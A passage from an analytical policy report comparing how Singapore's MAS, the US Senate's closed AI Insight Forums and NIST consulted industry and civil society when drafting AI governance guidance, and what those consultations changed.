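| Approved, of those unable to repay | 10 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Approved in total | 820 (82%) | 580 (58%) |

Suppose the bank has set the minimum ratio at 80 per cent. If it is concerned with eligible applicants, it compares approval rates among people able to repay. Both groups have a 90 per cent approval rate, so the ratio is 100 per cent and the model passes. If the bank is concerned with inclusion, it compares approval rates among all applicants. The younger group's rate is 71 per cent of the older group's, so the model fails.

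The first measure is defensible because a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower too. But the bank chooses the measure, and a debt adviser or a refused applicant might choose differently. Real data are also less complete than the table suggests, because a bank observes repayment only for people it lent to and has to estimate how many of those it refused would have repaid.

With the Veritas software, two banks can run the same calculation on their own data, a supervisor can ask for the figure, and outsiders can inspect the code. A written report, like the one that told firms and regulators what members of the Bank of England's first forum thought about bias, could not have made this possible. Writing software also required the consortium to define phrases like "systematically disadvantaged" precisely, which committees can usually avoid doing.

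The Veritas software supplied fairness calculations but did not settle whose disadvantage counts. In January 2026, more than seven years after FEAT and five years after the fairness method, ASIFMA (2026) was still asking MAS for a clearer definition of "protected attributes" in Singapore. ASIFMA is a trade association with about 150 members in Asian finance, mostly financial institutions. It also wanted guidance on proxy variables (inputs such as a postcode that can stand in for a protected attribute) and on how far fairness testing should go. The firms evidently did not think that anyone with authority had told them which groups to compare.

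### MindForge and its manuals

MAS launched Project MindForge in mid-2023, when banks were starting to test generative AI. Its first phase brought together six banks (Citi, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB) with Google Cloud, Microsoft and Accenture. The second phase ended in March 2026 with a consortium of 24. The MAS announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), describes the members as banks, insurance companies, capital market firms and "other industry partners". That description does not appear to include consumer groups or unions.

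MindForge produced handbooks, whereas Veritas had produced software. One handbook is for executives, and the law firm Linklaters describes its aim as AI use that is "rapid but responsible". The longer Operationalisation Handbook explains how to put a risk framework into practice, and a supplement of case studies records what member firms tried and learned. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on safeguards for generative AI, with a spreadsheet tool, four days after MAS released the longer MindForge handbook.

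A conventional advisory group would probably have found the case studies the hardest part to write. The Bank of England's forum asked regulators for case studies in 2022, while in Singapore the firms wrote their own. However, companies choosing which of their projects to describe are unlikely to pick projects that embarrass them.

The manuals have no legal force, but lawyers treat them almost as official guidance. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* singles out MAS's draft guidelines and the MindForge handbook as two particularly important recent "guidance documents". Bank compliance departments will probably treat the manuals the same way, especially as MAS itself published the handbook and expects it to be updated to reflect MAS's supervisory expectations.

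### Where the guidelines came from

In mid-2024, MAS reviewed how selected banks manage their AI models, and in December it published the good practices it had seen. Clifford Chance's *Good Practices for AI Model Risk Management for Singapore Financial Institutions* (2025) lists the areas the MAS paper covered as governance, risk management systems, development and deployment, generative AI and third-party AI. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners reported in *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* that MAS was already considering supervisory guidance for all financial institutions, which would build on these areas.

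MAS released that guidance for consultation on 13 November 2025. In its announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), MAS said the draft built on the 2024 review and on discussions with firms. The three texts are closely related, as their headings show.

| MAS paper on its bank review, December 2024 | MAS draft guidelines, November 2025 | MindForge handbook, March 2026 |
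|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Oversight of AI risk management | Scope and oversight |
| Key risk management systems and processes | Key AI risk management systems, policies and procedures | AI risk management |
| Development and deployment | Key AI life cycle controls | AI lifecycle management |
| No matching heading | Capabilities and capacity | Enablers |

MAS's draft guidelines took one heading, on key risk management systems, almost word for word from its earlier paper, and two other headings cover similar ground under new names. The handbook came four months after the draft, and MAS describes the handbook's four sections as "aligned with" the proposed guidelines. MAS therefore seems to have set most of the structure, and the consortium to have followed it. The banks influenced the guidelines mainly by being inspected, since the good practices that MAS collected were theirs.

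The origin of the last row is less clear. It has no counterpart among the 2024 paper's headings, and the consortium's work on the subject appeared at about the same time as the draft. Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, describe the handbook's section on enablers as covering staff skills, a risk-aware culture and good data management. MAS could have taken the idea from the consortium, or the consortium from MAS, because MAS was working with the firms throughout.

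The draft and the handbook also overlap in content. Under the draft, firms were to identify where they use AI, keep an inventory and rate each use by risk. The second section of the handbook covers the same three tasks, with practical detail on how to organise them. The draft's passages on testing draw on the older work on fairness, or at least fit it well. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS expected firms to test systems for fairness alongside performance, stability and robustness, and to analyse results for subpopulations. The Veritas software does this kind of analysis, but it was common in the research literature before Veritas existed. The draft also went well beyond fairness, requiring independent validation of high-risk AI and the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaved.

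### What the consultation changed

The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, judged the draft generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected it to require major compliance work. Letters from two trade bodies set out changes that parts of the industry wanted.

ASIFMA supported the overall approach but asked for many changes. It objected to a dedicated committee on AI risk, which MAS had proposed for firms whose overall exposure was material, arguing that most firms already had committees that could do the job. It wanted global banks to be able to rely on committees and inventories run from headquarters. Most of its members also opposed using complexity as a main criterion of risk, alongside a system's impact and the firm's reliance on it. They argued that a simple model that decides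 who gets a loan may be dangerous, while a complicated internal tool may be harmless. A member of the Bank of England's Consortium had similar doubts about classifying models by complexity.

ASIFMA wanted MAS to apply the guidelines to suppliers' AI mostly when a firm buys that AI directly. The draft could also make a bank responsible for AI that a supplier uses to deliver another service. ASIFMA thought this was unworkable because nearly every supplier would soon use AI somewhere and a bank can't inspect systems that run entirely on the supplier's side.

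The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers with US$54.3 trillion under management, went further and opposed the guidelines themselves. It argued that existing rules were adaptable enough for AI and that prescriptive guidelines could deter fund managers from innovating. It encouraged MAS to concentrate on collaborative work such as MindForge "rather than creating new regulatory guidelines".

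MAS went ahead anyway with final guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations: oversight with clear accountabilities, risk management across the AI life cycle, management of third-party AI risks, and application in proportion to risk.

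Firms are accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS does not appear to have narrowed this responsibility as ASIFMA had asked. Neither Tan nor Xinhua reports what happened to the dedicated committee or to complexity as a criterion.

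The industry clearly gained on timing. The draft proposed a 12-month transition for all requirements. ASIFMA did not object to 12 months if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but it also suggested a longer or phased timetable, with the inventory, life cycle management and third-party governance as candidates for more time. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, the final version's parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capabilities from 7 October 2028. If MAS grouped the requirements as it did in the draft, the inventory is due in 2027 and third-party controls in 2028, so ASIFMA got extra time for two of its three candidates.

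This also means that the controls closest to customers take effect last. In the draft, fairness testing and monitoring after launch were both life cycle controls. Firms will have to be clear about who is accountable for a lending model a year before they are expected to test whether it is fair. The order is practical because a bank can't test systems it has not yet identified, but a biased model could keep turning down the same person during that year.

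MAS answered respondents in its media statement by reporting "strong support" for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. That fairly describes ASIFMA's letter but not the Investment Company Institute's, and support for a general approach is little guide to respondents' views on the disputed points. The PRA's reply to its consultation on model risk was more useful to outsiders because it went through the objections and explained which clauses had changed.

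### Practical supervision or self-chosen tests

Supporters of the Singapore model can argue that much of this work would not otherwise exist. Supervisors rarely know how a bank's systems behave in daily use, and small firms lack the staff to turn a principle into a procedure. ASIFMA's letter supports this argument, since the association wanted templates and tailored help for smaller firms. MindForge published much such material seven months before the guidelines became final. Practical tools also make it harder for a firm to claim that nobody knows how to comply.

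MAS did not let the tools replace the rules, either. The Investment Company Institute had proposed something close to that, and a regulator captured by its partners would have been strongly tempted to agree. MAS also kept the position of its 2018 FEAT principles that financial firms are accountable for the third-party AI they use. This suits technology suppliers in the consortium, such as Microsoft, because the accountability falls on their customers. But the principle is older than the consortium, and MAS has far less authority over software companies than over the financial firms it supervises.

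Critics also have a good argument, mainly about the tests rather than the text of the guidelines. A guideline that firms should test for fairness does not determine which groups to compare, which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Veritas members designed the method for answering these questions, and each bank then answers them for itself. The companies could therefore accept a fairly demanding guideline while keeping control of what counts as a pass. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Bankers naturally think first about eligible applicants, since wrongly rejecting them loses the bank customers, and the consortium had no members who represent the people affected by these decisions.

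MAS's position makes this harder to correct, because it must develop Singapore as a financial centre as well as supervise the sector. ASIFMA's letter mentions the authority's "overarching aim to drive AI adoption" and suggests that the guidelines repeat it. A supervisor that wants firms to use more AI has some reason to prefer tests that firms find comfortable, but it also has reason to avoid a scandal over biased lending that would damage trust in the sector. The public record doesn't show which reason has mattered more to MAS.

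MAS could reduce the problem while keeping the consortia. It could name the groups that every lender must compare, require each bank to report more than one fairness measure, or invite a consumer association to help choose the software's defaults. ASIFMA's request for a definition of protected attributes suggests that firms might welcome the first.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, will be a harder test of the arrangement. ASIFMA wanted more guidance on systems made up of several agents, and MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on what extra guidance would be useful. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) reported in July that MAS and companies were already developing a framework under BuildFin.ai, an MAS programme that brings together technology providers, research institutes and financial institutions.

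With the FEAT principles and the draft guidelines, MAS had a text before the consortium filled in the detail. For AI agents, the joint framework with industry may come before any MAS text. If MAS then bases its guidance on that framework, the firms will have helped write the first draft, which everyone else will then comment on.

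## The US Senate's closed AI Insight Forums

Between 13 September and 6 December 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, hosted nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums to find out what both parties would support in an AI law. His co-hosts were Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The central banks in London and Singapore consulted people about guidance they could issue themselves, but the senators needed both chambers of Congress to pass a bill and, normally, the president to sign it.

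In May 2024 the four senators published a nonbinding roadmap for AI policy. Little of it appears to have become law by December 2026. The closest match is a statute on intimate deepfakes, which probably resulted more from its sponsors' work than from the forums.

### Who came

The hosts drew up the guest lists and, unlike the Bank of England, do not appear to have asked for applications or published selection criteria. Axios (2023) reported that more than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer asking to be heard. The campaign group Fight for the Future wanted more organisations representing Black, disabled and queer people to be included.

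The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, named every participant in an appendix to the roadmap. The list has 174 entries for 169 people, because five people attended twice. The table sorts the entries by the affiliation printed beside each name. Investors and consultancies count as business, and think tanks and professional associations count as non-profits.

| Forum | Companies and trade bodies | Unions | Non-profits | Universities | Officials and others | Total |
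|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | 19 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| 2. Innovation | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| 5. Elections | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 8. AI risks | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
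| 9. National security | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| All nine | 76 | 16 | 53 | 22 | 7 | 174 |

Business accounted for 44 per cent of the entries overall and 61 per cent at the first forum, which attracted by far the most senators and press. Unions outnumbered companies at the workforce forum. Some labels make the mix look more balanced than it was. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, counts as a non-profit participant because he chairs a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Even so, the participants were a much broader group than those at either of the Bank of England's forums.

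### Behind closed doors

Schumer wanted the forums to replace ordinary hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, because he thought hearings were unsuited to AI, according to VentureBeat. Rounds defended closing the forums to the public as a way to avoid grandstanding, NBC News reported in *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*.

Fortune (2023) reported that each technology leader at the first forum had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. Only the four hosts could ask questions aloud, but other senators could submit theirs in writing. Democrat Elizabeth Warren called this lobbying behind closed doors, and Republican Josh Hawley declined to attend.

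Schumer asked the room whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. At the second forum, he described this as an established consensus. The vote resembles the show of hands in Arnstein's New Haven example. But participants disagreed about how to regulate AI. Some favoured licences for certain AI systems, but IBM's chief executive opposed them, and Schumer told reporters that no consensus had emerged, according to Roll Call (2023).

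From the second forum onwards, participants submitted written statements, and Schumer's office published them. The roadmap's appendix links to 20 statements from the 21 people at the second forum but to none from the first. The public therefore has no official text of what Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or Sam Altman told the Senate at the first forum. The published statements include one that a nurses' union submitted seven weeks later.

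Most of what outsiders know about the discussions comes from interviews that Miller (2023) collected for the website Tech Policy Press in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. The interviews suggest that participants did argue. At the eighth forum, Schumer gave each participant up to 30 seconds to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell noticed that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. At the ninth, companies urged the government to make "big bets" on AI, and a union president replied that this meant spending billions of taxpayers' dollars and needed strict oversight.

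However, the 16 participants in the fourth forum had only two hours to cover credit, housing, health care and policing, among other subjects. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about bias in banking but did not get a second turn to speak.

### Firm on money, tentative on rules

The roadmap came out on 15 May 2024. Its most specific request was that Congress spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation "as soon as possible", with emergency money to fill the gap until then. The senators also supported the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared computing power and data, and funding for the government's new AI Safety Institute. The roadmap also listed many defence projects.

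The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, proposed the $32 billion figure in 2021, before the forums began. Schmidt had chaired the commission, and Ylli Bajraktari had been its executive director. Both took part in two forums, and Bajraktari attended the one on innovation, which endorsed the figure. The senators wrote in the roadmap that all of that forum's attendees agreed on spending at least as much as the commission had proposed. But in closing remarks that day, published by Senate Democrats, Schumer said that "almost all" of the experts called for robust federal investment. Without a transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone dissented.

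The senators mostly asked committees to "consider" or "explore" regulation, but they firmly backed a comprehensive federal privacy law. They also encouraged committees to develop legislation on AI-generated child abuse material, supported considering laws against other harmful deepfakes, and suggested a risk regime based on what AI systems can do.

Some requests can be followed from the forums into the text:

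- An attendee at the first forum told Fortune that there seemed to be broad support for independent assessments of AI systems. The senators asked committees for a framework setting out when evaluation before release should be compulsory.
- Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, wanted a ban on opaque models in high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate, interpretable model could do the job. The senators asked committees to explore "if and when" an explainability requirement might be necessary.
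- The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, while film studios worried about free speech. The senators suggested considering whether such protection was needed, "consistent with First Amendment principles". Each side got something, though the union got only a question.
- Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, wanted an expert digital regulator. The senators did not propose one.

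Companies that asked for research money and easier government purchasing did much better. The senators gave appropriators a funding target and lists of agencies and programmes, and supported streamlining federal procurement. But Schumer had made innovation central to the project before the first forum, so the overlap between the companies' requests and the senators' proposals does not prove that the companies influenced them.

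### The shadow report

Five days later, on 20 May, the privacy group EPIC and 52 other organisations and advocates published a rival text, according to EPIC (2024). Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024) groups 206 existing resources under eleven headings, such as labour, immigration, competition and climate, and calls for enforceable law on each. Its contributors declined to analyse the roadmap in detail because they thought engaging with the product of such a process was futile.

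They counted 41 per cent of forum participants as affiliated with the technology industry, which fits the table above. They overstated some of their other criticisms. They wrote that the roadmap "pledges" $32 billion, but four senators cannot pledge public money. They also wrote that the conversation entirely left out AI's effects on the environment. But Miller lists environmental risks among the topics of the fourth forum, and the senators asked for surveys of data centres' energy use, though they treated energy mainly as a matter of cost and competition with China.

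Several forum participants were almost as critical. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University complained that the senators had ignored repeated advice to fund research on AI's social effects (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the roadmap to a treadmill. IBM's chief executive praised it, as did Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Omaar, who had attended the eighth forum, thought the roadmap would help the US avoid Europe's mistakes.

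### What became of the recommendations

*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that Schumer replied to critics that the roadmap was meant to inform committees, and that he hoped for bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of 2024. Bills that had not passed lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

| Request in the roadmap | What followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
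| At least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI | Congress does not appear to have come near this level |
| CREATE AI Act | The bill lapsed in January 2025, although the National Science Foundation had begun a pilot of the shared resource a year earlier |
| Protection against AI-generated election content | Three bills cleared a Senate committee and then lapsed |
| Action on intimate deepfakes | The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025 |
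| Comprehensive privacy law | None appears to have passed |
| A framework for export controls on powerful AI systems | The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025, and the next administration dropped it that May |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it a month after the roadmap. The forums may have had some influence, since Klobuchar attended several, but the bill would very likely have passed without them. A wave of fake nude images of schoolgirls and celebrities had already made the subject urgent, and the first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for the bill in 2025.

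The election bills are a better test, because Schumer had called the subject one of the highest priorities. Klobuchar had introduced two AI election bills, in May and September 2023, before the first forum met. The Senate Rules Committee, which she chaired, took up three such bills on the day the roadmap came out. They did not become law before the 2024 election, although Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule. Bills like these need either 60 votes or the consent of every senator to move quickly, and Republicans controlled the House, but the nine forums had not produced that kind of agreement.

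The bills had stalled before the change of government, so it can't explain most of the failures, but it did make a revival less likely. Republicans took the Senate in January 2025 and Schumer lost control of the agenda, although Rounds and Young were now in the majority and could have pressed for the roadmap's proposals. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. By that summer senators were arguing about whether Congress should stop states from passing their own AI laws, and in July they voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill.

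In March 2026 the White House had its own framework for Congress. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, hoped to get a bill to the president that year, but Republicans disagreed about how far to go, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

The roadmap also had little influence on the executive actions in the table. The research pilot started before it, and the Commerce Department had been tightening controls on AI chips since 2022.

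### Did the senators learn, and did the companies steer?

The organisers' best defence is that the forums were meant to teach senators. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, who attended the sixth forum, thought this mattered because lawmakers need basic knowledge to avoid mistakes. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, expected nothing from the first forum but said afterwards that it was extremely helpful.

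Falling attendance weakens this defence. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, but only about 20 came to the second, according to VentureBeat. At the last five forums, Miller recorded 15 senators besides the hosts, and only one, Bill Cassidy, was a Republican. Most of those who kept coming were Democrats, who lost their majority a year later. Staff, who do much of the drafting, also came, so the forums may have been more educational than these figures suggest.

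The argument that closed sessions encouraged candour is weaker. Participants spoke freely, but many then repeated their views to reporters, and most had put them in writing. Company heads were also willing to speak in public. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's open AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, lists Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the witnesses. The closed format mainly let senators and executives avoid an exchange on the record.

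Schumer announced the forums' topics in June 2023, before any forum met, and chief executives of the largest AI companies dominated only the first forum. Critics are therefore only partly right that chief executives set the agenda. The executives may have influenced it through earlier private contact, which would not appear on any attendance list. Friends of the Earth points out that Schumer had met Musk to discuss AI regulation in April 2023.

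There is much stronger evidence for the complaint that nobody had to answer. At the first forum, most of the senators in the room asked the executives no questions. The hosts had no duty to respond to the advice, and they did not explain why they passed over ideas such as a new regulator. Their summaries of the discussions attribute views to "some participants" or "many participants". The PRA, by contrast, had to answer the respondents to its model risk consultation.

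AI Now, a research institute that contributed to the shadow report, went further and called the forums a stalling tactic. But committees kept working. Three held hearings on AI in the week of the first forum, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said the forum was speeding up its work, according to Axios (2023). Her committee approved a batch of AI bills in July 2024, including the CREATE AI Act. The delay came from the Senate's leadership. In November 2023 Schumer promised legislation within months, but the roadmap did not come out until the following May, less than six months before an election.

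## The US safety institute's consortium and public comments

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's measurement laboratory. It cannot make rules for AI companies, but it writes guidance that organisations may choose to follow. This work did not require votes in Congress, which the Senate's AI bills lacked. Since 2021 NIST has consulted outsiders on AI mainly through the open drafting of a general framework for managing AI risk, a consortium attached to its AI Safety Institute, and written comments on draft guidelines. The most important of those guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, covers the misuse of powerful models.

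Open drafting and written comments left texts that outsiders can compare. The consortium, with more than 200 member organisations, was by far the largest standing body of the three, but it has left almost nothing to examine. After a change of president, NIST rewrote the consortium's purpose, and the misuse guidelines never got past their second draft.

### A framework drafted in the open

Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework in a statute that took effect in January 2021. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four parts: deciding who is responsible for AI risk (govern), working out where a system will operate and whom it might harm (map), testing it (measure) and acting on the results (manage).

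NIST staff wrote the AI Risk Management Framework. They asked the public for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December, released full drafts in March and August 2022, and held three workshops during the process. The final version came out on 26 January 2023. By then NIST had received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, and it posted the comments on its website.

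In its first draft, NIST sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into three classes: technical characteristics such as accuracy, "socio-technical" characteristics such as privacy, and guiding principles, which included fairness. The second draft replaced these with a single list of seven characteristics that put fairness alongside security and reliability. This made fairness look much more like a property to test for, whereas a company working through the first draft might have treated it as a value to endorse. The comments are public, but there are so many that it is hard to credit any one of them with the change.

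NIST also made agreement easier by leaving the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, out of its framework. A bank and a consumer group can therefore both support the framework, much as Singapore's banks could accept fairness principles that did not specify how large a gap would be unfair.

### Two hundred members and a research agreement

NIST invited organisations to join the consortium on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed nine tasks, including guidance on red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses), environments for testing models, tools for authenticating digital content and criteria for AI workforce skills.

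NIST took organisations first come, first served, provided they could contribute expertise, products, data or models, unlike the Bank of England, which picked members for their seniority and tried to balance them. The inaugural list from NIST (2024) has 224 different entries: 117 companies, 52 non-profits, 38 universities or their research centres, 14 trade and industry bodies, and three government bodies. The members ranged from OpenAI, Google and JPMorgan Chase to Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company, and the New York Public Library.

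The consortium also had types of members that the British and Singaporean forums lacked. The AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, joined provisionally through its technology institute, as did two other groups as members in their own right, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS.

Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, facilities and results but doesn't let the laboratory pay the partner. According to VentureBeat, members also paid $1,000 a year. Even for a charity, that fee is small compared with the cost of the staff time.

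According to VentureBeat, the consortium planned to work on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking AI-generated content. NIST promised in the founding notice that the work would be "open and transparent". By May 2026, membership had at some point passed 280, but NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

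No public document can be confidently credited to the consortium. NIST's main 2024 guidance on generative AI, a supplement to the risk framework, drew on a separate working group that was open to the public. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft published at the end of July, covers the same subject as one of the consortium's current task groups, but NIST issued it under a different project, before the consortium's own work had restarted.

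There are decent reasons to keep some of this private. A company won't describe its model's weak points in front of rivals and hackers, and new measurement methods take years to develop. Those reasons justify withholding test results but don't explain why the public couldn't see a list of projects.

Members may still have influenced NIST's guidance through the consortium. They included the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group; the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in Oxford; and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body. All three also sent NIST written comments on AI 800-1, so at least some members did not see the consortium as a substitute for putting their views on the record.

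### What the comments changed in AI 800-1

In July 2024, NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1, which covers dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that could also help someone do harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The guidelines are voluntary, mainly for developers, and set seven objectives: identify how people might misuse the model, plan for that risk, protect the model, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose what was done.

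More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented. In NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency announced a second draft on 15 January 2025 and named five main changes:

- an appendix on ways of measuring misuse risk
- appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse
- more emphasis on marginal risk, the additional risk that a model creates
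- wording to make the guidelines fit open models, which anyone can download
- advice for others in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores

NIST gave commenters a less detailed response than the PRA gave respondents on model risk. It did not go through the objections or explain what it had rejected, and it had no duty to, because AI 800-1 is not a binding rule. Commenters could still compare the new text with their letters, and several did.

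The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for strict safety rules, reported the clearest match between its earlier feedback and the second draft. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several matching changes, including greater detail on timelines across the life of an AI system. It also praised the new advice for the supply chain, which covers eight kinds of actor and suggests, for instance, that platforms hosting models should have systems for monitoring and reporting misuse.

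The AI Alliance, a coalition started by IBM and Meta to promote open AI development, stated that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The changes on marginal risk and open models were the most valuable to developers like its members. Under the marginal risk approach, a developer assesses how much a model adds to existing dangers. A model that repeats instructions a search engine can find in a few seconds adds little, however dangerous the instructions are. The analysis is sensible, but it reduces what a developer has to answer for, and the result depends heavily on what the developer assumes an attacker could find elsewhere.

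The change for open models also appears in the heading of one objective. The first draft's third objective was to manage the risk of model theft. In the second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the objective is to protect the model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)". The qualifier matters to developers that publish their models for anyone to copy, since they have no need to guard against theft.

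The AI Alliance's claim is plausible but unproven. Marginal risk was already in the first draft, and NIST described the change as a clarification. Another Commerce Department agency had also used marginal risk as the basis for a July 2024 report on open models, which advised against restricting them at that point. NIST could easily have made both changes without the AI Alliance's letter.

SIIA thought the first draft treated dual-use models as too uniform. It asked NIST to recognise how poorly anyone can yet measure misuse risk and to label some practices "aspirational". In a footnote to the second draft, NIST conceded that the science may not allow a developer to achieve some objectives fully, in which case the practices serve mainly to make progress towards them. That is close to what SIIA meant, though NIST did not use the word "aspirational". The first draft had already discussed the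 difficulties of measurement, so SIIA probably affected the wording at most.

NIST responded less fully to one request. In ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse after release. NIST's second draft says the public can report misuse to the police, incident databases and companies. It does not appear to set up its own reporting system, at least in the main text, though that would have been an odd thing to do in guidelines for developers.

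The comments led to new material on biosecurity, cyber and supply chains, which made the draft longer and more specific, and to wording on marginal risk and open models that gave developers more room. All seven objectives remained in some form, and companies that disliked the whole exercise gained little. NIST could not have imposed binding duties, even where groups wanted them.

The second round of comments closed on 15 March 2025. CDT (2025) and IST (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank in California, both commented again. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also sent a detailed submission, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The centre studies epidemics and biological threats, so the new appendix on biological misuse fell within its field. Schuett, Williams and colleagues had commented for GovAI in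 the first round, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, after two earlier submissions to NIST that year. Such repeated commenting is unpaid work for experts.

As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have followed the second round of comments with a new draft or a final version. The listing in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), last updated in January 2025, still shows a second public draft with comments due that March. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article for the AI audit firm BABL AI, includes a later update that describes the project as active as of August 2025. This is weak evidence that work continued, and the documents that followed suggest that NIST's attention moved elsewhere.

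The later documents in the same series mostly concern measurement. In February 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reported that NIST wanted comments on AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST, AI 800-3 covers the statistics of such tests, and AI 800-4 organises findings from practitioner workshops and a literature review. These subjects are useful, and the workshops were another way to take outside advice. But a developer deciding what to do with a model that has failed a test for biological misuse would get more help from the unfinished AI 800-1.

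### A new president and a new name

The second draft of AI 800-1 came out five days before Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order. NIST had set up the consortium "in service of" that order's priorities, so the revocation removed its main mandate. The risk framework was better protected because it is based on a statute.

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a reworded research agreement. According to the magazine, the agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills members should contribute, and a new passage gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". A month later, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners outside government.

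The consortium's agreements are not public, but NIST publishes an invitation to new members, and the skills it lists can be compared with those listed in 2023. NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026.

| | November 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills on one list only | AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming, socio-technical methods | Security vulnerabilities |
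| What members' models and data should support | Safe and trustworthy AI systems | Development of "super intelligence" systems |
| How the consortium will work | An "open and transparent" hub | A hub, with the full list of activities, goals and outcomes available to members |

The right-hand column uses "super intelligence" because the president ordered that term to replace "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September. NIST did not mean that the consortium now works only on machines more intelligent than people.

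The public list therefore supports the central part of Wired's report, since all three terms the magazine named are missing, along with four others. The other half of the report can't be confirmed from the list, which doesn't mention ideological bias. Any passage on it would have been in the agreement, and NIST may have removed it since March 2025.

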